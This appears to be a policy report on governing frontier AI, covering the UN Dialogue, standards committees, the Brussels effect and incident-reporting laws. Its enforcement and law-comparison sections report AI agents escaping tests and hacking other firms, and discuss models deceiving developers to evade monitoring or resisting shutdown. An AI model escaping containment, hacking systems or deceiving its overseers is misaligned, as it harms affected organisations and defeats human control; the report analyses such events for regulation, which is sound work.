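People who want the UN to lead on AI usually start by pointing to the countries absent from other initiatives. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* found that 118 countries were in none of seven major governance initiatives outside the UN. Many of them sent delegations to Geneva. Roughly 88 of the 163 delegations there must have come from these countries, even if all 75 other states attended.

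Representation could also change what a rule contains. Suppose a group of rich countries defined a "serious" incident by the financial damage it caused. An AI failure that shut down clinics across a poor country might then fall below the threshold, because equipment there is cheap and wages are low. A delegate from that country would probably notice this problem in the first draft.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage is its combination of universality and political legitimacy, but concedes that universality also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Critics make a similar point. Ayalew and his co-authors remark that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues", but the Geneva speeches were often just that. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, had asked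 in its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), for agreed definitions of red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody should allow. It wanted to judge the Dialogue by its tangible outcomes as well as the quality of its discussions.

Governments designed the Dialogue for discussion, so it makes little sense to fault it for not legislating, but that doesn't help anyone who needs a rule. Discussion is useful at this stage because states still have to agree on what counts as a violation of AI norms. A forum in which most of the world takes part is a reasonable place to begin, provided that what states agree on is eventually written down.

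The UN can also deliver practical help. On the second day in Geneva, UN agencies presented an expanded online hub that lists more than 1,000 of their AI projects, including training and fellowships. But coordination is weak even here. Only 87 of the 623 capacity-building projects run by UN bodies involve more than one body, according to the UN's transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

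Money also limits the legitimacy argument. An equal seat is worth less to a government that can't afford to send anyone who understands the subject, as Zambia's abstention illustrated. Resolution 79/325 provides no new budget for either body and relies on voluntary contributions for travel. A coalition that wants support from African and Pacific states could probably win some goodwill by paying for their delegates to attend.

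The UN has a strong claim to be the place where the world's governments form a collective view of frontier AI, but there is little reason to think it could act on that view. The two sides of the argument over its role are mostly addressing different questions, one about the UN's legitimacy and the other about its capacity to act.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors', who only had to summarise, because this Dialogue has to agree common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects this duty to shape the whole process, from the choice of themes to how the co-chairs run consultations.

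The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September 2027, and the Assembly may use it to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Neither has a fixed end date, so both will presumably continue if the Assembly decides nothing. But the wording gives any government that dislikes them an occasion to propose closing or weakening them, well before the Panel's first members finish their terms. Supporters will be negotiating over whether the bodies continue and over their content at the same time, and may be tempted to concede on one to win the other.

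This is the UN's most promising opening on the six-question test. The mandate covers safe AI but excludes military systems. Dates are set, the text is still unwritten, and companies can attend. The voting rule is a weakness because "common understandings" will be hard to claim if a major power openly dissents. Another weakness is that the process has no link yet to anything binding.

### What could happen to the sample rule

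A coalition could take the sample rule to several parts of the UN:

| Route | The most it could plausibly achieve | Main obstacle | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | A brief comparing how existing laws define a serious incident | It may not recommend a rule | Annual report, at the May 2027 Dialogue |
| Common understandings | Incident reporting named as a shared priority | A major power can withhold agreement | 3–4 May 2027 |
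| Compact review | The same words in a text that all members adopt | The text would not bind | September 2027 |
| General Assembly resolution | A call on states to require reports | States that vote against can ignore it | Any session |
| Security Council decision | A duty on every state to require reports | Five vetoes | None set |

The most likely success is a sentence in the common understandings. A coalition might propose that states should ensure that developers of the most advanced models report serious safety incidents to a public authority within a fixed time. After several months of consultation, the sentence might read that states encourage the sharing of information on AI incidents, as appropriate. That wording would omit who must report, to whom and by when, which is the substance of the rule. The coalition should probably fight hardest to keep the reference to developers, because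 national legislators can choose an authority and a deadline themselves but would get little help from a text that leaves out who must report.

The coalition could keep some of the detail by referring to work done elsewhere. The OECD (2026) asked the Dialogue to build on existing efforts and to help make different governance systems compatible. The OECD already runs an incident database, so a UN text could refer to a shared vocabulary for incidents without 193 governments negotiating one. A Panel brief could compare existing definitions first, since that is analysis and not a recommendation.

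This would not oblige OpenAI or any other developer to file a report. It could make a national law easier to pass, because a minister in Nairobi or Seoul could present the bill as something countries around the world had already endorsed. It would also make a developer's failure to report slightly harder to defend.

The coalition would do better still if it took the governments' own ranking seriously and presented incident reporting as a form of capacity-building. Most countries host no frontier developer, but an incident can still affect their hospitals and ministries, as one did in Australia. If the rule required the authority that receives a report to warn the affected country and help it understand what happened, those governments would gain something they lack. This requirement might bring in many of the 79 without putting off the 57, as long as nobody ties it to technology transfer.

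## Can technical standards bodies write the rules for advanced AI?

A UN text could call for developers to report serious incidents, but a safety engineer would still need to know which events count, when the reporting period begins and what to put in the report. Technical standards bodies settle details like these. They have working procedures and voting rules, and the companies concerned already attend their meetings. They could write most of the sample rule, but they could not make any developer follow it. So far they have also produced little that deals specifically with frontier models.

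The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it up in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. China's is a government agency, while the American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit.

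### From proposal to published standard

Each national body that takes part runs a *mirror committee*, in which companies, academics, officials and sometimes consumer groups work out the national position. A country can join SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote at every stage, or as an observer, which can attend and comment. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps in their joint directives, and ISO/IEC (2024) add procedures specific to JTC 1.

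| Stage | What happens | Time | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five that will send experts (four in a small committee) |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Not fixed | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | Members comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
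| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote, including those outside SC 42 | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote again | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |

The votes and comment periods for an ISO or IEC standard take 38 weeks by default, not counting the drafting between them. If a project has not reached the final vote after 36 months, ISO and IEC cancel it automatically, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

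Consensus here means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, and the committee's leadership judges whether that is so. It does not require unanimity, and ISO and IEC add that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

The double threshold at the enquiry stage can produce surprising results. Suppose SC 42 has drafted a standard for incident reports, and 45 national bodies vote on it:

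| Voters | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 participating members | 22 | 8 | 73% in favour, so the draft passes the first threshold |
| 15 other national bodies | 10 | 5 | No separate threshold |
| All 45 | 32 | 13 | 29% against, so the draft fails the second threshold |

The draft fails even though 71% of the countries support it. However, the count leaves out abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. If three of the five outside opponents had sent no comments, the count would be 10 against out of 42, or 24%, and the draft would pass. A country that wants to block a standard therefore needs someone who can write a technical objection.

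### Where a small delegation can change a clause

The working group is the best place to change the text because it doesn't take votes. Its experts act in a personal capacity and work by consensus, so a large country's experts have no formal advantage over a small country's.

Suppose the working draft requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of *confirming* it. An expert from a small country points out that a developer could put off confirming it for weeks. She proposes that the 72 hours start when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and she brings the exact wording. If nobody objects strongly, the project leader will probably add it to the draft. At the UN, a change of that size could take months of consultation.

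Working groups are often short of people. Davenport, who convenes a European group working on data and bias, marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed" in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. He asked his audience to get their national bodies to nominate them, or just to email him suggestions and papers.

A delegation's influence shrinks as the text advances. The committee must respond to every comment on a committee draft, and two participating members who disagree with the secretariat's plan to move on can force a meeting. By the final draft, ISO and IEC accept no technical changes.

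International non-profit associations can take part without going through a country. With liaison status, they can propose new standards and nominate experts, but they cannot vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve an association's application for this status. A network of AI safety groups with members across several regions might qualify, but a single developer would not.

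### How a voluntary standard gains force

The EU has the most developed system for giving standards legal effect. The system dates from 1985 and relies on *harmonised standards*, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which is known as the *presumption of conformity*. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies.

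Trade law links international standards to national rules more weakly. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate products to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Peru won a case against the EU under this rule in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard let other species carry the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Although the food standard was voluntary, the EU changed its law after losing the case.

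This would help the sample rule only a little. The agreement does not oblige any government to regulate AI, and it covers goods, whereas developers mostly supply frontier models as online services. The agreement could even be an obstacle, because if an international standard allowed 30 days for a report, a government that wanted 72 hours might have to defend its stricter rule. This risk is modest because the WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases in 2019, so a losing government can avoid a final ruling by appealing.

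A buyer can also write a standard into a contract. Anthropic obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, in January 2025 though no law required it, presumably in part because business customers ask for such certificates. In the 1890s, American fire insurers went further and backed the laboratory now called UL, which tested electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Insurers of frontier AI would need similar data on losses, and incident reports are one of the few possible sources. So insurance may only become useful to a coalition after someone else has got incident reporting working.

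### What the existing standards cover

In June 2021 two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its first standard for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and that it became applicable on 14 October. The standard has also spread beyond the EU. The British standards body, BSI, published it in July, according to *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

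EN 18286 changes little for frontier developers, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The Commission asked only for standards on *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A firm that sells a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model can use EN 18286 to show that it manages the tool properly, but the standard does not address whether the underlying model could escape a test environment.

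ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap, because a frontier developer can get certified under it without anyone having tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

The work of other bodies comes somewhat closer. At the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Study Group 21 is working on benchmarks for AI. IEEE, an international association of engineers, has standards on the ethics and transparency of autonomous systems. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes guidance that others often treat as a standard, and some of it deals directly with the most capable models.

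| Document or project | Subject | Does it cover frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Only the developer's management system |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk systems | No, unless the developer also supplies such a system |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logs kept by AI systems | Not specifically, but logs are evidence after an incident |
| ITU Study Group 21 | Benchmarks | Possibly, depending on what it tests |
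| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Not specifically |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Risks of generative AI, including how to disclose incidents | Partly, as voluntary guidance |
| NIST's draft on misuse risk (2024, revised 2025) | Misuse of powerful general-purpose models | Yes, as voluntary guidance |

The documents that come closest to addressing frontier models are thus guidance from one government's agency, and no other country had a vote on them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a shared database of AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and an internet engineering body. The database makes existing standards easier to find, but it does not supply the missing international standards for frontier models.

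### Is the process too slow?

JTC 21 has been slow. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, and the first took legal effect almost three and a half years later. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double between five and nine times during a standards project that used its full 36 months. A standard for testing models' hacking ability, for example, could be out of date before it was published.

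Slow standards can also hold up laws. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about JTC 21's delays and was considering other ways to help companies comply. In July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026), partly because the standards were late. Opponents of a legal duty could exploit this by agreeing to the duty in principle and insisting that it wait for a standard.

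A committee can move faster by publishing a *technical specification*, which skips the enquiry stage and needs a single eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority. It can also meet an urgent market need with a *publicly available specification*, which may adopt a document that another organisation has already published. Standards on some subjects also go out of date more slowly. The fields on an incident form (what happened, when, to which systems) would probably still make sense after several generations of models.

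### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

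The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. This count and Corporate Europe Observatory's could both be accurate, because an independent expert may well be a consultant, whom the Observatory would group with the companies. The Observatory's sample also covers less than half of the 300 or more experts that the ITU attributes to the committee.

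Outsiders cannot easily find out who employs JTC 21's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who decided in November 2026 that the Commission had not acted improperly. But she also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

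Companies need to take part in writing standards, but they do not hold every important post. An association for small businesses convenes the working group that developed EN 18286, and the European consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. This shows that determined outsiders can participate. It is weaker evidence that they can win arguments, because the minutes are not public.

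The money and time required keep many others out. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. Even reading a draft can cost money. The German standards body, DIN (2026), priced the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. The EU gives the four bodies that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

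The problem is presumably worse for poorer countries. A participating member that fails to vote gets a reminder and can then lose its status, so joining SC 42 commits a national body to years of work. Kerry and colleagues argue that low- and middle-income countries need wider access, to make the standards legitimate and because these countries have different needs. A coalition could provide that access cheaply by paying for one competent expert for three years, which would probably change more text than sending a minister to a summit.

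### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China each have one vote in SC 42. In the worked ballot above, either would have needed at least ten allies to block the draft. This is an advantage over the Security Council, where either can veto a resolution alone.

The rivalry matters more outside standards committees, because neither China nor the United States has to use a standard it dislikes. The two countries are also diverging on testing. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. As Tanner and colleagues note, the American executive order of June 2026 gave NIST only a consultative role in the new arrangements for frontier models, although a centre within NIST has its own testing agreements with leading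 developers.

A coalition would do better to start with an incident report form than with a benchmark. A benchmark shows whose models are ahead, so each government has a reason to fight over its design. An incident form does not rank models, and an American and a Chinese engineer could agree on how to record the time of an event without conceding anything.

### Should engineers decide how much risk is acceptable?

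Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews that it was "deeply problematic" for the Commission to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body. Standards have long covered things like the strength of a lift cable, but for AI the EU is using them to implement requirements on fundamental rights and bias, where engineers have no special authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that either the AI Act or the standards would answer the hard political questions these requirements raise.

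ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a committee can settle such a question without outsiders noticing. When the Commission considered whether the standard could meet the AI Act's quality management requirements, it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts defined risk and in the purposes of their management systems. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully and still fail to manage the risks legislators had in mind.

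The Commission noticed and ruled the standard unsuitable. European governments and the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. These are decent safeguards, but they depend on an authority with enough staff to check the standards. The Commission had about a dozen officials reviewing JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. A smaller government that copies an international standard into its own law may have nobody to review it.

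The objection is largely right about thresholds, such as how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop. It is much weaker against methods of measurement and record-keeping. A standard can define the levels on a scale and leave legislators to decide which level triggers a duty.

### A standard form for incident reports

For the sample rule, SC 42 could write a reporting format with a list of fields and a severity scale. An invented scale might look like this:

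| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model tries to leave its test environment and the controls stop it |
| 1 | It gets out but reaches no outside system |
| 2 | It enters an outside system and copies data |
| 3 | It disrupts an essential service or contributes to a death |

One country could then require reports from level 1 within 72 hours, and another only from level 3 within fifteen days. Authorities in both could still read and compare the reports, and a developer would need only one form. The wording of each level would be a political choice. A purely financial threshold, for example, would miss the clinics, so delegates from poorer countries should be in the working group.

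No vote on such a standard is pending, but unlike at the UN, a coalition can create its own deadline. One friendly national body files a proposal with a draft attached, which starts a 12-week vote. To pass, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote and, in a committee of SC 42's size, five countries willing to send experts. The coalition could start from the common reporting framework for AI incidents that the OECD published in 2025, and a technical specification based on it could plausibly be ready within two years.

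SC 42 does well on most of the six questions. Its mandate covers AI, the companies can attend, and no single country can block a draft. It lacks a link to binding rules, and the EU is the obvious place to look for one. The European committee must consider adopting SC 42's standards, according to the terms of reference in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.

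The Commission would first have to ask for such a standard, since its existing request covers only high-risk systems. Its review checklist could be an obstacle, because it calls for requirements on products, not on the companies that make them, and a reporting rule applies to companies. But the Commission accepted EN 18286, which is also about how companies organise themselves, so the checklist probably wouldn't rule out a reporting standard. A coalition should therefore lobby the Commission for a request while it recruits its five countries, and should not ask the EU to suspend the existing duty until the form is ready.

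## Can one jurisdiction's law become everyone's rule?

A government can regulate AI developers without waiting for a UN text or an international standard, by passing a law for its own market. Foreign companies that want to sell there have to follow it. Some may follow it everywhere, because running two versions of a product can cost more than running one. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the *Brussels effect* in a 2012 article, after the city where the EU's main institutions are based.

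In the *de facto* form of the effect, companies apply an EU rule worldwide even though no other government asks them to. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy the rule into their own laws, often with encouragement from companies that already comply and want local rivals to bear the same costs. The sample rule needs both, because a developer could build a worldwide system for detecting incidents to comply with EU law and still send its reports only to Brussels.

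### What the EU requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI fall on models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that developers of less capable models have no comparable duty to report.

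The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act. Euronews reported that about 26 companies had signed by the start of August 2025, but Meta refused. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer of frontier models is on the list.

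Sources disagree about how much protection a company gets from signing the Code. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes a presumption of conformity for companies that follow it. Schwab and colleagues reply that the AI Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Their reading fits the text better, since the Act only lets developers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. In principle, the AI Office could therefore find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the law.

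### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can export its rules if it has a large market, the capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules, and if the target of its rules cannot easily move away and the product is not worth making in separate versions for different markets.

The EU meets the first condition fairly comfortably. It has 450 million consumers (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*), and its companies buy a lot of software. A developer could do without this revenue for a while, but would lose these customers to a competitor.

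Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They include commissioning independent evaluations with access to source code. But Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety organisation, has warned that the Office is under-resourced and that developers may end up leading the Code's implementation. The Office has bought in some of the missing expertise. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

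The EU's preference for strict rules has weakened. In 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments to the Act, deferred the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament had backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). The official reason was that standards were late, but World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* notes that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies had pushed back, and that the American commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused the deferral, but the delay gives other governments a reason to wonder whether an EU rule will last long enough to be worth copying.

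The delay also affects an early prediction by Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), who studied the draft Act and tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of it. They thought the de facto form was particularly likely for large American companies with high-risk systems. The EU has now postponed the duties on those systems but kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

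Consumer law differs from corporate tax because companies cannot move the consumers it protects. A bank can shift its profits to another country, but a developer that leaves the EU cannot take its European users with it. It can, however, refuse to serve them. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mostly about data protection. If developers did this often, European users would get worse models and nobody else would get the EU's safeguards.

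*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. For frontier models, much of the disagreement is about Bradford's last condition.

### One model or two?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued in an April 2026 article, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that AI developers can vary their compliance by country in a way that firms could not with data protection. To comply with the EU's data protection regulation, firms rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and afterwards had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents around it, giving European customers the full risk assessment and other customers whatever their own law requires. Running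 two tiers adds little cost because the developer has already paid to build the model.

Iradukunda had argued the opposite in October 2025. She said the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, so a developer would have to customise its model for each market to avoid applying them worldwide. She concluded that the cost of this makes the Code a global baseline for its signatories.

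Their views are closer than this suggests, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that the EU may eventually require changes to these models themselves, and that the changes could shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough. It therefore matters how much of the Code already requires changes to the model itself.

Some of the Code's safety measures affect a model everywhere. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from the training data, the model lacks that knowledge in every country. Protection against theft is even harder to limit to one region, since a thief who copies the model from a badly guarded server in one country can use it anywhere. But the Code also lists filters on what users type and what the model answers, and a developer can switch those off by region.

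An invented example shows how the costs work. Suppose a safeguard makes a model slightly less useful, and offering it outside the EU would lose the developer €40 million a year in sales:

| Type of safeguard | Yearly cost of keeping a separate EU version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changed training, so a second model needs its own tests and upkeep | €60 million | One model with the safeguard everywhere |
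| A filter that the developer can switch off by country | €2 million | The safeguard in the EU only |

The Brussels effect would thus spread one safeguard and not the other, though both are in the same Code and from the same company.

Researchers could test part of this from outside by sending identical dangerous requests to a model through accounts in Germany and Brazil. If the model refused the German account more often, the developer would be applying different safeguards by region. Identical refusals would be weaker evidence for Iradukunda's argument, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety policies before the Code and might have applied the same measures without it. To show that the EU made the difference, researchers would need a measure that signatories adopted after the Code and non-signatories did not, or internal records that give the Code as the reason.

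The best evidence of whether EU rules change what developers do worldwide would be a case in which the AI Office ordered a change that a developer disliked. The developer could make the change worldwide, make it only in the EU, or withdraw the model from Europe. Its choice would be stronger evidence than many documents in which the company's wishes and the Code happen to agree.

Incident reports support Christoph's argument, since a company can easily send one to Brussels and to nobody else. But his February article also describes how companies could prepare their European compliance documents in a form that regulators elsewhere can use. If the EU makes this reusable version cheaper than a separate package for each country, companies will choose it even if no foreign law requires it. He thinks this would work best in countries that import AI, because those with industrial ambitions may prefer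 to build up their own evaluators. He also warns that firms are already building compliance systems around their own interpretations of the rules, and that these systems will be costly to unify later.

### The first enforcement cases

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate a breach, order a correction or impose a fine (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

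The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September journalists asked the Commission about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their tests in July. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

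By mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so whether the EU's reporting duty covers the escape may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe. If the exclusion applies, the duty would miss the stage at which developers deliberately test a new model's most dangerous abilities.

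### California and New York

California, by contrast, regulates developers where they build their models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so California can reach them without a Brussels effect, and they cannot escape the law by withholding a product from Californians. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's model but has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

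| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
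| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

New York's deadline, which looks the strictest, starts only when the developer itself determines that there is something to report, so a slow internal investigation could delay the report. The penalties also differ widely. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, which would probably worry more about publicity.

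The definition of an incident matters more than either number. SB 53 covers theft of a model and loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

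Four invented events show how differently the laws would treat the same facts:

| Event | EU, with the Code's deadlines | California |
|---|---|---|
| A released model causes a long regional power cut that injures nobody | Report within 2 days | No report unless the damage passes $1 billion |
| A thief copies a model, with no injuries so far | Report within 5 days | No report |
| An agent escapes a test before release and copies a hospital's files | Report within 5 days, if the Act covers the test at all | Probably no report |
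| A model in everyday use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Probably no report until harm follows | Report within 15 days, if the risk of catastrophe has grown |

The hospital case could fall outside both laws. Europe's law lists a broad range of harms but may not cover the laboratory. California's does, but it mostly applies only after someone is hurt. SB 53 narrows the gap a little by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

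### How far other countries have followed

Few governments have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the exception and finds that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, thinks the Act fits the theory of experimentalist governance better than the Brussels effect. In experimentalist governance, a regulator sets broad goals and revises the details as it learns from practice.

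Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this in their mapping of twenty middle powers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the original legal texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used AI models to find and code many of the provisions, but a researcher checked each one against the text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every country. When a completed search found nothing, the team recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish countries without a rule from those nobody had examined.

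The 101 laws, guidelines and strategies reviewed contain 382 provisions. Of these, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and over half of those come from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding.

The study's headline claim that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models is slightly too strong, because its detailed findings include a similar duty in Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. Korea is also the only other jurisdiction in the sample with a computing threshold in law, but its version is narrower because a model must exceed 10²⁶ operations and also meet tests of how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with half that much computing would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside Korea's threshold.

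The results on incident reporting are worse. The authors say an effective reporting duty needs four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a penalty for not reporting. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are European rules about AI systems, and the third covers Brazil's courts. Even the EU's duty on developers of the most capable models is incomplete by this test, because only the Code, not the Act, sets a number of days. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

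Several countries handle AI incidents through reporting channels they built for something else. Korean guidance asks financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about an AI incident that could threaten the financial system, even if it has not happened yet. India routes reports of some AI incidents through its cybersecurity agency, with a six-hour deadline. These channels are very useful because they already have staff and a telephone number. But a channel that only covers data breaches would receive no report about a model that resisted shutdown without leaking anything.

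India has also deliberately left penalties out of its plan for a national incident database, to encourage companies to report incidents. Aviation regulators have long had some success with a similar approach, which probably suits near misses better than disasters.

The authors conclude that countries can close many gaps on their own before any international agreement. Often a law lacks only one part, such as a named body to check compliance. Dubai's financial free zone filled a gap of this kind in 2026 by adding a certification scheme to prohibitions it had adopted in 2023. A country that cannot punish a foreign developer could keep a database of incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office, which can punish the developer. Iradukunda, who proposed this, concedes that the better-resourced partner would tend to set the agenda.

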